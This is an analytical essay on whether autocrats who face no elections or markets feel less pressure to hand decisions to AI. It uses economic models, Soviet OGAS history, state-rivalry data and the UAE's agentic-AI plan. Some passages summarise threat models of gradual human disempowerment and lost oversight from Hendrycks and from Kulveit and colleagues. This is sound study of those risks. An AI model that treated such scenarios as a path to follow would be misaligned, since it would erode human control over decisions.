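# Do insulated authoritarian rulers face weaker pressure to delegate to AI than democracies and firms?

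## What delegating decisions to AI means, and which pressures push rulers toward it

Delegating to AI means letting an AI system make, or effectively settle, a decision that a person used to make. Governments and firms already do some of this, and several writers on AI governance expect them to do far more because they think institutions that keep slow human decision-makers will lose to rivals that do not. This argument is more plausible for a company with competitors or a politician with an opponent than for a ruler who has neither. If such rulers can keep human officials making decisions for decades while others automate, then competition pushes only some institutions to delegate. Otherwise, even the most closed governments will eventually hand decisions over to AI.

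A foreign manufacturer asks two neighbouring monarchies, both invented for this example, for permission to build a plant. In the first, the application passes through four offices and the minister's desk and comes back after six weeks. In the second, an AI agent (software that pursues a goal through a chain of steps with little supervision) checks the zoning, tax and security files and issues the permit in twenty minutes. The manufacturer builds in the second country. The first ruler has lost some jobs and tax revenue, but he won't lose his throne over a permit. How many such losses would it take before he changed how his ministry works?

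The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of hereditary rulers, has announced plans that resemble the second monarchy. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, promised that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). He wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", and said he would measure departments by their speed of adoption. A consultant quoted in Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026) predicted that an agent could settle a trade licence or a visa renewal in one session, where residents now face forms, queues and follow-up calls. Such forecasts come largely from people whose firms sell these systems or advise on them, so the twenty-minute figure is still only a promise.

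### From advice to action without review

Using AI is different from delegating decisions to it, and counting the two together causes confusion. Delegation is a matter of degree. At the low end, the system only advises. It summarises a manufacturer's file and recommends an answer, but an official reads the file, weighs the recommendation and decides, so the official is using the system as a tool. A greater degree is approval by default, where the system's proposal takes effect unless an official objects in time, or where an official must sign but signs whatever arrives. At the far end, the system acts and nobody reviews the individual case.

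The UAE's target could fall almost anywhere on this scale. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reports that more than 100 federal officials met in August 2026 to launch the project's strategy and policy part, with the official line "Human leads, AI enables". That sounds like the advisory end of the scale, while the prime minister's "decides, executes" sounds like the other end. Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the government can reach 50% if it counts services in which AI merely assists, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thought that trust, governance and accountability still hold back full autonomy in complex decisions. A ruler could therefore meet the target while delegating very little,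 or miss it after delegating a great deal.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

An official who signs whatever an AI system proposes keeps all his powers on paper, but the system effectively makes the decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. They ask when different people hold the two. Their examples include shareholders who barely control their board and presidents who control only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

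In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose a project. With probability E, the superior learns which project is best, picks it, and gets its full value, B. Otherwise she knows nothing about the projects. If the subordinate has studied them, which happens with probability e, she does best to approve his proposal, because a project she chose without information would probably be worse. His proposal is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely his aims match hers. Her gain from knowing the best project herself, compared with relying on him, is therefore (1 − αe)B.

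To illustrate that expression with invented numbers, a superior with a mediocre clerk, whose e and α are both 0.5, gains three quarters of B by being informed. With a system that is right about the facts 95% of the time (e = 0.95) and whose aims match hers at α = 0.9, she gains only about 15% of B. If finding out takes her three weeks, she will usually sign without checking. As the advice gets better and she trusts it more, she has less reason to check it, and eventually she is no longer making the decisions, though she never chose to give them up.

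Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency also push superiors to delegate, and AI aggravates both. The more subordinates a superior supervises, the less she can learn about the work of each, and a ministry could run thousands of AI agents. Checking also takes time, so when a decision soon loses its value, she checks briefly or not at all. They also described an arrangement between prior approval and full delegation, in which the subordinate acts first and the superior may stop him afterwards. Because stopping him is disruptive, she does so only when letting him continue would do more damage. For a government that has dismissed its clerks, the disruption would include having to find people who can still do the work.

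The model is about employees, and only part of it applies to AI. Formally giving a subordinate the right to decide helps mainly by making them work harder and more willing to take the job, and software needs no such encouragement. But a superior can still lose real authority to software, because that depends only on who knows more and who has time to check. An autocrat who guards his power and never formally delegates anything may still find, after some years, that he lacks the knowledge or time to change the decisions issued in his name.

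### The competition argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gave an early account of why people might delegate decisions to AI, in a story it labels hypothetical. People at first check the output of their AI systems carefully. After months or years without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. Then they set vaguer tasks, and a system that used to write advertisements to detailed instructions now plans the campaign. Next they give AI systems bank accounts, control over other systems, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that go along. Each step is small and makes sense on its own, but together the steps move up the scale from advice to action without review.

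In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers at all levels of society will come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who give in will displace those who resist. This could happen without any AI system plotting it. Aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it, because the pressure comes from competition among the institutions that use the systems. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour will have little reason to represent them.

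They gave three reasons for states in particular to adopt AI: geopolitical competition, administrative efficiency, and enhanced control over the population. None of these requires an election or a market. A hostile neighbour threatens an autocracy as much as a democracy. No voter or creditor punishes an autocrat for a slow ministry, but efficiency still appeals to him because he can spend what he saves on clerks on soldiers, subsidies or palaces. Enhanced control probably appeals more to an autocrat than to anyone else, since he has more to fear from his own population.

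These are reasons to use AI, but they don't equally support delegating decisions to it. The administrative savings come from removing people from the process, so efficiency pushes rulers toward full delegation. The desire for control does so much less. Surveillance software that flags names for a police officer leaves the decision to the officer, and may still give a ruler most of what he wants.

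### The sceptical reply

A sceptic can accept all three reasons and still reject the conclusion, because a ruler is displaced only if someone displaces him. A firm that decides slowly loses customers, then money, and eventually closes, without anyone having to intend it. A ruler whose licensing office is slow ends up poorer than he might have been, but he remains ruler.

Tom Davidson made a related objection to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he called very rough. He wanted a concrete comparison between the pressure to compete and the strong interest that people at the top have in not losing control completely. A few states and a few companies lead in AI, and by his count dozens of people control them. He argued that if their AI systems are obedient and honest, these people will be warned in time. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes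 cooperation easier to sustain. He could not see concretely how the process would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of the AI laboratories. He guessed that, with technical alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The sceptic's case is stronger still for an autocrat, and I know of no better version of it. Davidson, arguing against himself, listed democratic checks and balances among the things that make coordination hard, because they spread the decision over so many people. An autocrat has fewer people to persuade. He also has the authority to refuse, and nobody is ready to punish him for it. He may have a motive to refuse too, since a useful technology can strengthen the people who would replace him (the political replacement effect).

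Davidson, however, defends the ruler's hold on outcomes, not the six weeks. He expects people to end up doing almost none of the work or decision-making, and thinks this is good if the AI systems are well aligned, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. A ruler could accept all of this, delegate nearly everything and stay in power. The claim that insulated rulers can keep slow human decision chains goes further than Davidson's and needs its own evidence.

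In the comments under the post, Kulveit questioned whether formal power would go on producing real power. His example was the British crown. Officials still do many things in the king's name, and the tax authority descends from customs collectors who date back to about the 13th century, when the king had a real say in what they collected and could spend it. Another commenter objected that the crown did not lose this power peacefully: Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up the rest because they had seen what happened to their predecessors. The objection looks right about the large transfers of power, but a tax office can grow beyond any monarch's understanding without violence, through the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe. A co-author of Kulveit's thought that some leaders would simply accept a hundred years of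 wealth and power in exchange for their AI being in charge afterwards.

### Four threats that could force a ruler's hand

If force took power from the kings, we should ask who could use force, or something like it, against a modern autocrat. An insulated ruler here is one whom no fair election can remove and whose state does not depend on winning in open markets. Many rulers meet the first condition. The V-Dem Project, which measures democracy around the world, counts 92 autocracies in its 2026 report, according to Fortune (2026). Far fewer meet the second, because most autocracies trade, borrow and seek investors.

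The UAE government is insulated from elections but not from international competition. It competes for capital and talent, and Computer Weekly described its AI spending as an instrument of national competitiveness. Its plan to delegate work to AI shows that a government without elections may choose to do so with no visible threat to its survival, but not what a ruler cut off from world markets would do. Insulation can also weaken the checks on delegation. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* noted that such systems face little oversight in a country without democratic checks and with limited press freedom. An elected government with the same plan would face scrutiny from an opposition, the courts and the press.

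Four threats could turn an attractive option into a forced one, and they fall very differently on different institutions.

| Threat | Insulated ruler | Elected government | Private firm | State-owned firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing an election | No | Yes, every few years | No | No |
| Bankruptcy | Indirectly: an empty treasury leaves soldiers unpaid | Indirectly: a debt crisis costs votes | Yes, all the time | Weakly, where the state covers its losses |
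| Foreign defeat or coercion | Yes, depending on neighbours, allies and weapons | Yes, on the same terms | Through its home state, by war or sanctions | Through its home state, by war or sanctions |
| Coup or uprising | Yes, often the main danger | Rarely, where democracy is long established | No | No |

A threat pushes leaders to delegate to AI only if faster or cheaper decisions would reduce it. Such decisions directly reduce the risk of bankruptcy, which is why Hendrycks's story sounds most natural when he tells it about companies. Voters like quick permits but punish a government whose software wrongly cuts off their benefits, so an elected leader can lose votes by automating or by refusing to. The pressure from foreign threats depends on the decision. Taking six minutes to respond to an incoming missile might lose a war, but a six-week wait for a factory permit will not, at least not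 soon.

Coups have the weakest link to slow administration. Officers rebel over pay, promotion, purges or defeat, not over a slow licensing office. Fear of a coup can still push a ruler toward AI, because he may prefer agents that cannot conspire against him.

The lost factory matters to the first of the two invented monarchs because its revenue would have helped pay his soldiers, and because a hostile neighbour might one day turn its industrial strength against him. If he has oil and a powerful ally, neither problem may trouble him for a long time. If he has neither, the six weeks are more dangerous than they seem to his ministers.

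## When rulers block a new technology

Rulers sometimes refuse a technology that would make them richer because it would also strengthen their rivals. A monarch who turns away a foreign factory loses jobs and tax revenue, but accepting it might create a wealthy industrialist with thousands of employees and political ambitions. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) built a mathematical model of this fear of losing power in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* and called it the political replacement effect.

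The model was built to explain why some nineteenth-century states industrialised quickly and others didn't. In it, the safest rulers adopt the new technology. This is awkward for the sceptic, who expects those rulers to be the ones who can safely refuse it.

### The ruler's choice

The model has one ruler, many citizens and an endless supply of challengers. Citizens produce output and the ruler takes a fixed share of it in tax. Each period runs in this order:

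1. The ruler adopts the new technology or blocks it. Adoption costs nothing and multiplies output by α, so α = 1.2 means a gain of 20%.
2. A random draw sets how much it would cost the citizens to replace him. The cost can be negative, if he is so incompetent that the country would be better off without him.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him.
4. If they replace him, the new ruler decides whether to adopt, and in the model he always does.
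5. Whoever is in power collects the tax. A ruler who has lost power gets nothing from then on.

The ruler's chances at the third step depend on two more numbers. The first, entrenchment (μ), is the average cost of removing him once he has adopted the technology. At μ = 0 he has no advantage over a challenger, and at μ = 0.5 nobody can remove him. The second, γ, measures how much adoption erodes his position. If he blocks the technology, the average cost of removing him is γμ instead of μ. If γ = 1, adoption does not weaken him, and if γ = 3, it cuts his entrenchment to a third.

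Now consider the citizens. If the ruler has adopted, a challenger can offer them nothing better, so they replace him only when doing so costs less than nothing. The model spreads the cost evenly over a range of width 1 around its average, which gives him a probability of ½ + μ of staying. If he has blocked, a challenger would bring the gain he refused, worth α − 1. Citizens then replace him whenever the cost is below that gain, and he stays with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). He therefore adopts when

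α · P[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]

where P keeps each probability between 0 and 1. On the left is his chance of surviving if he adopts, multiplied by the larger output he would then tax. On the right is his chance of surviving if he blocks. With a 20% gain and γ = 3, three rulers who differ only in entrenchment choose as follows.

| Entrenchment (μ) | Chance of staying if he adopts | That chance × 1.2 | Chance of staying if he blocks | Choice |
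|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Adopts |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The ruler with no entrenchment adopts the technology because he would probably lose power if he refused. The fully entrenched ruler adopts it because he collects 20% more tax at no risk. The ruler between them refuses because he is completely safe if nothing changes, and adopting would give him a one-in-four chance of losing everything in return for 20% more tax. With these values of α and γ, rulers block the technology only when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.33.

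(The paper also offers a shortcut for finding the blocking rulers, γ > α + 3(α − 1)/2μ. It leaves out the cap at 1, so it goes wrong for well-entrenched rulers. At μ = 0.4 it predicts blocking, but the full rule gives 1.08 against 1.00 and the ruler adopts.)

An insulated ruler can be anywhere in this table. He faces no elections, but μ also covers removal by coup or uprising. Acemoglu and Robinson have citizens replace the ruler only for simplicity, and say that a revolution or a coup would give similar results. A king whose cousins command the army may well be the half-secure ruler in the middle row.

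The bottom row still gives the sceptic some support. The fully entrenched ruler adopts only because he wants more money and because adoption is assumed to be free. If adoption also led to a year of quarrels with his ministers, he might decide that the 20% was not worth it, and nobody could punish him for refusing.

### Why adoption would weaken a ruler

Whether a ruler blocks depends on γ. If adoption made citizens richer without otherwise affecting the ruler's position, they would be less likely to replace the ruler, and no ruler would block. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Robinson add that rulers will always adopt technologies that raise output without raising the risk of replacement. They give three reasons why the risk might rise.

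A new technology can threaten a ruler in three ways. First, it can enrich his rivals. Nineteenth-century factory owners gained most from industrialisation and used their wealth to compete for power. Second, it can move unrest to places where he isn't looking for it. Suppose he has 100 battalions and ten provinces, and knows that only two of them are rebellious. He puts 50 battalions in each of those two. After new industries arrive, he no longer knows which two are dangerous, so he spreads his army evenly, and the next rebellion meets ten battalions instead of 50. Third, a ruler who has survived is good at surviving under present conditions, but he may be no better than average at surviving when conditions change.

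A ruler blocks a new technology only if adopting it would greatly erode his entrenchment. With a 20% gain, the ruler at μ = 0.25 blocks only if γ is above 2.4, meaning adoption would wipe out more than half of it. No ruler in the basic model blocks a technology that at least doubles output, because even one with only a 50% chance of staying in power after adoption would break even.

Rulers are more likely to block a new technology when part of their income doesn't grow with it. Acemoglu and Robinson extend the model by giving the ruler rents of this kind, such as income from land or natural resources. Take the ruler at μ = 0.4, who has a 90% chance of surviving adoption and narrowly adopts in the basic model. If half of what his office is worth to him comes from such rents, only the other half grows by 20%, so adopting is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 to him. Blocking is worth 1, so he blocks. A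 ruler who lives on oil income and can't fully trust his generals is therefore the sceptic's best example. Even his resistance may not last, because every ruler who falls is replaced by one who adopts, and the rents matter less as the economy grows. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this could take a very long time.

### A stronger neighbour

A foreign enemy changes the calculation because output also buys defence. In the extension that covers this, the ruler learns that another country may invade in the next period. The enemy's technology is δ times the ruler's own, and φ measures how dangerous it is. A successful invasion removes him for good. He now adopts when

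α · P[½ + μ] · P[α/(φδ)] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)] · P[1/(φδ)]

The new terms are the ruler's chances of escaping invasion, with the technology on the left and without it on the right. When φδ = 1.5, the half-secure ruler faces a one-in-three chance of invasion if he blocks the technology and a one-in-five chance if he adopts it. Adopting is worth 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and blocking is worth 1.00 × 0.67 = 0.67. He therefore adopts the technology he refused in peacetime, although his domestic rivals are as dangerous as before.

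A foreign threat doesn't make the ruler accept every new technology. Suppose the technology raises output by only 10%. Once the threat is serious, the enemy's strength cancels out of the comparison between accepting and blocking, which leaves 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.75 = 0.91 for accepting against 1 for blocking. The ruler blocks however strong the enemy is, because a 10% gain improves his odds in a war too little to make up for the risk at home. This matters for the six-week permit, because a faster licensing office might add a percent or two to a country's output, and in this model a foreign threat does not make a gain of that size worth a real political risk.

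### How good is the historical evidence?

Germany fits the model best because its rulers changed their minds. In the first half of the nineteenth century the Junkers, Prussia's landowning nobles, opposed factories in the east for fear of socialism. From the 1850s they formed an alliance with the industrialists that secured their political position, and their resistance faded. On an index of industrial output per person where Britain in 1900 is 100, Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913. Austria-Hungary, where the monarchy still feared for its power, rose from 11 to 32. Acemoglu and Robinson see the same fear in Russia before its defeat in the Crimean War, and they see Japan as an example of the effect of foreign threat.

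They call these readings "necessarily speculative" and say that the ideas still need proper statistical testing. The main difficulty is that nobody measured μ in advance. A historian can therefore say that a regime that adopted a technology must have been either very secure or very insecure, and that one that blocked it must have been somewhere in between. One of the historians they quote on eastern Germany also attributes its few factories partly to a lack of natural resources.

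The model also has only one technology, which a ruler must accept or reject as a whole, whereas real rulers can adopt some technologies and block others. According to another historian quoted in the paper, the Prussian state of the early nineteenth century was interested only in industry "with military utility" and was at first suspicious of railways. An autocrat who fears AI companies could buy targeting software for his army and still make factory owners wait six weeks for a permit.

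### Applying the model to AI

The 2006 paper is about industrialisation, so applying its model to AI is an extrapolation. The value of γ for AI is unknown and probably differs between countries. If private companies own the data centres and earn the profits, AI could create the kind of rich rivals that worried nineteenth-century monarchs. A state that owns the computing power avoids much of that danger. Mass dismissals of clerks could cause unrest in cities that have always been quiet, and the dismissals would come early, while the gains in output might take years. This delay makes blocking more likely than the model suggests, because the model assumes the gain arrives at once.

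But AI may also strengthen incumbents, for instance by helping police find opponents before they organise. The model assumes that γ is at least 1. If AI entrenches a ruler, γ falls below 1, and adopting it both raises his tax revenue and makes him harder to remove, so the political replacement effect disappears. The sceptic's argument requires AI to be dangerous to rulers, but its best-known political uses help them stay in power.

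The UAE's plan to run half its services on AI agents looks like the choice of the fully entrenched ruler in the table, but it would also fit a less secure ruler who believes that AI will protect him. We can't tell which explanation is right without an independent measure of either the ruler's security or how much he expects AI to protect him.

The model also covers the country's economy but not the ruler's own decisions. Acemoglu and Robinson define technology broadly enough to include legal reforms and deregulation, so the model includes software that issues permits faster, but not software that chooses the ruler's budget or generals. A ruler in the model is either in power, with all the tax revenue, or out of power, with nothing. This leaves out a ruler who stays in power and keeps the revenue while a system he can't check makes the decisions, which is the loss of real authority that Aghion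 and Tirole describe. A ruler could rationally adopt AI everywhere in the economy and refuse it in his own office, and we couldn't use the model to estimate how strongly he wants to refuse.

There are also other people in a government besides its ruler, and they have positions to lose.

### OGAS, the Soviet computer network

The Soviet Union came close to trying something similar. From 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted the All-State Automated System (OGAS), a national computer network for managing the planned economy. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the state plan would still settle economic decisions, and computer models would make planning faster and smarter. On the scale used for AI, OGAS was near the advisory end, though some Americans feared that Soviet computing would go much further. According to Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet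 Union* (2015), Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an assistant to President Kennedy, warned in October 1962 that self-teaching computers might manage whole Soviet industries by 1970.

By 1970 Glushkov had a detailed plan and promises of support from Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the premier. Both men were absent when he presented the plan to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, on 1 October. The Calvert Journal reports that their absence encouraged the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, to push through a counterproposal. Garbuzov told the meeting that machines could already turn the lights in hen houses on and off, and that nobody needed a national network of them, according to BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016). His real motive was rumoured to be fear of losing influence to the Central Statistical Agency. The Politburo neither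 fully approved nor fully rejected the project, according to Benjamin Peters, whose history of the Soviet networks Yee (2017) reviewed in *How Not to Network a Nation*. Smaller regional and industrial systems went ahead, and Glushkov campaigned for the full network until he died in 1982.

Others besides Garbuzov opposed OGAS. Peters argues that the economic bureaucracy understood that computers "were not value-neutral: cyberneticists ran them", and had no intention of giving cyberneticists power. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* puts most of the blame on the Ministry of Defence, where each type of weapon had its own specialised computer and nobody wanted a common system. Factory managers had practical reasons to object. One, quoted in Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026), explained that the state set his wage fund and gave him a larger one for making narrow pipes. If a computer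 gave his orders to a more suitable factory, he would lose the money to pay his workers. He said that accepting the proposal would mean reforming the entire management system.

Brezhnev's ministers stopped OGAS, and they were not rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense. Brezhnev himself had apparently been willing to support it, and better information from the factories would, if anything, have strengthened the centre. The ministers' power depended on controlling information, and they were secure as long as nobody else had it. They resemble the half-secure ruler in the table, one level down. An autocrat who wants AI in his ministries may meet the same resistance from ministers whom he, like Brezhnev, needs.

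Peters and Yee disagree about how much this resistance mattered. Peters blames rivalry between self-interested administrators. Yee found that framework unconvincing and thinks OGAS failed mainly because it was a huge project that required rebuilding the whole Soviet economy at the same time. He adds that the Americans could build their first network cheaply because they had spare computers and telephone lines. If Yee is right, OGAS is a weaker guide to AI, because a ministry can now rent AI without a national construction programme.

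The foreign threat did lead the Soviet Union to build some computers. Gerovitch writes that in the early 1950s, while the press mocked American "thinking machines" as a capitalist fantasy, the Academy of Sciences and an industrial ministry ran competing secret programmes to build computers for military calculations. The armed forces in particular saw the risk of being left behind. Seven copies of the winning machine went into service for work that included the hydrogen bomb and missile defence, but there was no similar urgency about computers for civilian planning.

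An administration can adopt a technology without giving up any decisions, as the government did in the 1970s when it spent heavily on computerised management but left the balance of power alone. Gerovitch describes industrial ministries that behaved like separate fiefdoms, each building a system that could not communicate with the others. He also describes officials using the computers to protect their positions. By his figures, the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. That would be about 3,000 a year for every citizen, which is hard to believe. He reports that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to get approval to produce an ordinary flat iron.

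## How rivalry between states speeds the adoption of technology

Soviet leaders built military computers because they feared falling behind the United States. Many scholars of international relations think governments usually accept disruptive technology for similar reasons. Their argument starts from anarchy, meaning that no world government protects weak states from strong ones. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in 1979 that under anarchy states must keep raising their productivity and military strength to survive, much as firms must compete to survive in a market.

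Stronger rivals may defeat or bully a state that falls behind, or its rulers may see this coming and modernise first. Conquest has become rare since 1945, so most modern rulers would feel this pressure as fear of what rivals might do.

### Threats abroad and losers at home

Foreign threats speed the adoption of technology only when they outweigh resistance at home. Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues that scientific progress creates losers, and the university quotes him as saying that "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation". He calls the condition that overcomes them "creative insecurity". *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), a review of his book of the same name, reports that he defines it as the amount by which military and economic threats from abroad exceed the dangers of rivalry at home. A king with a hostile neighbour and loyal generals therefore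 has plenty of creative insecurity.

Taylor's account is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which a foreign threat can make a partly secure ruler adopt a technology he would otherwise block. Taylor's is broader because it also counts economic competition as a threat and includes domestic conflicts that would never topple a ruler.

*Mark Zachary Taylor IGL2018 Dinner keynote* (Taylor, 2018) compared national innovation rates between 1975 and 1995 with five levels of conflict, from no military action to war. Countries under greater external threat innovated more. The comparison alone is weak evidence that threat drives innovation, because a country like the United States may be both inventive and often in conflict for unrelated reasons.

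Taylor studied invention, but most countries invent very little. Foreign technology accounts for around 90% or more of the productivity growth that most countries get from technology, according to research cited in *Technological Change and the International System*, a 2021 article by the political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad. Milner and Solstad therefore studied why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

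### Why states of similar strength adopt faster

Their model has a government, a group of firms and a group of consumers. The government chooses how far to support a new technology, from 0, where it blocks the technology, to 1. Firms that profit from the old technology want less support and consumers want more. Each group rewards the government with money, votes or cooperation for moving toward the level of support it wants.

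Then, with probability p, the country falls into a dispute with another state. That state's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between −w and w, so w measures how widely states differ. (Milner and Solstad write γ for w, but here γ already stands for the erosion of a ruler's entrenchment.) Supporting the technology makes the country stronger. If one side is much stronger, the weaker backs down and takes a loss. If the two are close, both escalate, both are harmed by the conflict, and either may win.

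The competitiveness of the international system, τ = p/w, rises when disputes become more likely (higher p) or when states are closer in strength (lower w). When states are closer in strength, a small improvement carries a country past more of its possible adversaries. With w = 2, adversaries are spread over a range of 4, so a gain of 0.1 in strength overtakes one in forty of them. With w = 1, the range is 2, and the same gain overtakes one in twenty.

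An additional unit of support for the technology, s, is worth τ/2 in security to the government, and the same to the firms and to the consumers. The government counts this benefit three times because both groups' interests also reach it through their rewards. It raises s until the total gain of 3τ/2 equals the net domestic resistance to further support.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that this resistance equals s, so that it grows as support grows. With p = 0.2 and w = 2, τ is 0.1 and the government stops at s = 0.15. If other states become more alike in strength, so that w = 1, it stops at 0.30. The government goes further even though nobody at home likes the technology any better, because the firms that oppose it would also suffer if their country lost a dispute, and so they offer the government less to block it.

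In the model, nothing holds back a ruler who needs no rewards from anyone, so the slightest foreign danger leads him to support the technology fully. This is the opposite of what the sceptic predicts. However, the result depends on the model's assumption that the ruler fears losing disputes abroad but not losing power at home. If the model included a domestic rival plotting against him, he would again have a reason to refuse the technology.

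### Two centuries of tractors, telephones and steel

Milner and Solstad tested the idea on twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008, adding about 16,000 observations to an existing dataset. The technologies include ships, railways, telegrams, cars, tractors, computers and cash machines. For each country, they calculated the number of units per person and its annual growth. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to give it up, so a country that replaced telegrams with telephones doesn't look backward.

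They measured the distribution of power with an index long used in research on war. It gives each state its average share of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. From these shares, π, they calculated a concentration score for each year:

√[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where n is the number of states. The score is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state holds everything. Over the two centuries it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Low concentration stands in for a competitive system, and the appendix supports this choice: years with lower scores had more wars, more military disputes and higher military spending.

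Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. Use of a technology grew by 4.26% a year on average, but by an estimated 5.6% when the concentration score was one standard deviation lower (0.24 instead of 0.28). At the faster rate, the number of telephones per person doubles in about 12 years instead of 16. Civil war, war between states and changes in a country's political regime all had smaller effects in the same comparison.

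Milner and Solstad's standard error implies a range of roughly 5.4% to 5.8%, which looks too precise. The main test has 82,567 observations, but every country in a given year has the same concentration score, so there are fewer than 200 different values of that score. They grouped their errors by country and technology, which doesn't account for events such as a world depression that hit all countries in the same year.

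They also ran a fairer test with one observation per year, 188 in all. The effect is about the same size when concentration is the only explanatory variable. It shrinks by about a third once they account for the world's average level of democracy, so the same fall in concentration adds about 0.9 percentage points to yearly growth, with a range of about 0.6 to 1.2. After that adjustment, only one of their two alternative measures, the share of power held by the top four states, still has a detectable relation to worldwide adoption. The other is the number of coalitions that could dominate the great powers.

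The relationship between rivalry and adoption holds up better in other checks. It appears among both minor and major powers, inside and outside Europe, and when railways, other transport, communications or industry is left out. It is weakest without communications technologies, at about three fifths of the main estimate. The result for minor powers matters most here, because most autocracies are minor powers.

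### Whether power shifts before technology does

A country that builds steel mills becomes more powerful, so adopting technology can change the distribution of power as well as respond to it. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that technology and world politics influence each other.

Milner and Solstad's measure of power includes steel and energy, and the technologies they study include steel and electricity, so they recalculated the concentration score without steel and energy. The estimated effect grew slightly. When they calculated each country's score from all the other countries' power, the estimate barely changed.

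They also ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another beyond what the second series' own history predicts. Past concentration helped predict adoption. With one year of history, the test statistic was 17.7, far above 3.8, the value that chance would exceed one time in twenty. In the opposite direction it was 0.8. The pattern was the same with up to four years of history, with and without adjusting for war and regime. In one reverse test, however, which used three years of history, adoption predicted concentration with a statistic of 6.23, just under the 6.25 threshold for weak significance.

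Milner and Solstad say that the technique can show that one change predicts another, but not that it causes it. Something else, such as the spread of industry from Britain to its neighbours, could have evened out power between states and then sped up adoption a few years later. Milner and Solstad partly address this by controlling for each country's distance from places that already use a technology.

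### Sweden builds its railways

Milner and Solstad add the case of Sweden because worldwide statistics can't show a government changing its mind. By 1853, members of Sweden's parliament had been debating and rejecting state money for railways for more than 25 years. A count with royal permission had twice failed to raise private capital. Opponents claimed, among other things, that railways would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry, as the Prussian Junkers did.

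The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles from Sweden. Swedish politicians worried less about a direct attack than about what a war among the great powers might lead to, and parliament soon decided on large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Speakers had long agreed that railways could move troops, so the war added urgency but no new information. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

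Sweden's railways illustrate creative insecurity well, but they are a weaker illustration of the theory about concentration. Between 1845 and 1853 the concentration score fell by only a third of a standard deviation, which by the paper's main estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. Most of the push for railways seems to have come from the war itself. Gripenstedt's argument may also have been a convenient way to win over members who had refused railways on other grounds.

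Rivalry can also change how a government makes decisions. After a quarter-century of debate, a foreign threat led Sweden to give a navy engineer, Colonel Nils Ericson, what one history calls "authoritarian powers" to plan its railway lines and lead their construction. Ericson could make many decisions while consulting few people. An autocrat frightened by a neighbour could similarly abolish the four offices a manufacturer must go through to get a permit and let one trusted colonel sign instead, which would speed up the ministry without any AI.

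### Whether autocrats feel the pressure

Milner and Solstad explain when technology adoption speeds up across the world, not which countries adopt faster. Their score is the same for every country in a given year, so it can't be used to compare how democracies and autocracies respond to rivalry. They control for democracy, but leave to later work whether political institutions make rivalry matter more or less. We would most like this question answered, because an insulated ruler facing foreign danger might adopt technology faster than an elected government, more slowly, or only in his army.

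In a passage that Milner and Solstad quote, Taylor concludes that competition, above all between states, causes innovation, and that domestic institutions and policies do not. If he is right, freedom from elections does very little to protect a ruler from pressure to adopt technology, because the strongest pressure comes from rival states. Milner and Solstad have some evidence against so strong a claim, since they found that countries adopted technologies somewhat faster as they became more democratic.

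One of Milner and Solstad's variables, the change in military spending by a country's neighbours and, weighted by distance, by the great powers, does differ from country to country. It comes closer to measuring the threat a particular ruler faces. A one-standard-deviation rise in this variable goes with only about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth in adoption, against 1.3 for a fall in worldwide concentration. *Online Appendix* reports a different kind of estimate, used to deal with reverse causation, in which the relationship is slightly negative. The evidence that adoption is faster in eras of rivalry is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a threatened ruler adopts faster than a safe one.

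### Machines in use and decisions handed over

The data also cover machines across a whole country, so a rise in telephones per person might come from shops and households while every ministry went on working as before. Milner and Solstad say they did not study changes in management practices. Delegating decisions to AI is a change in management practice as much as an adoption of technology, so their results are evidence of how much AI a country would use, and only indirectly of how much it would let AI decide.

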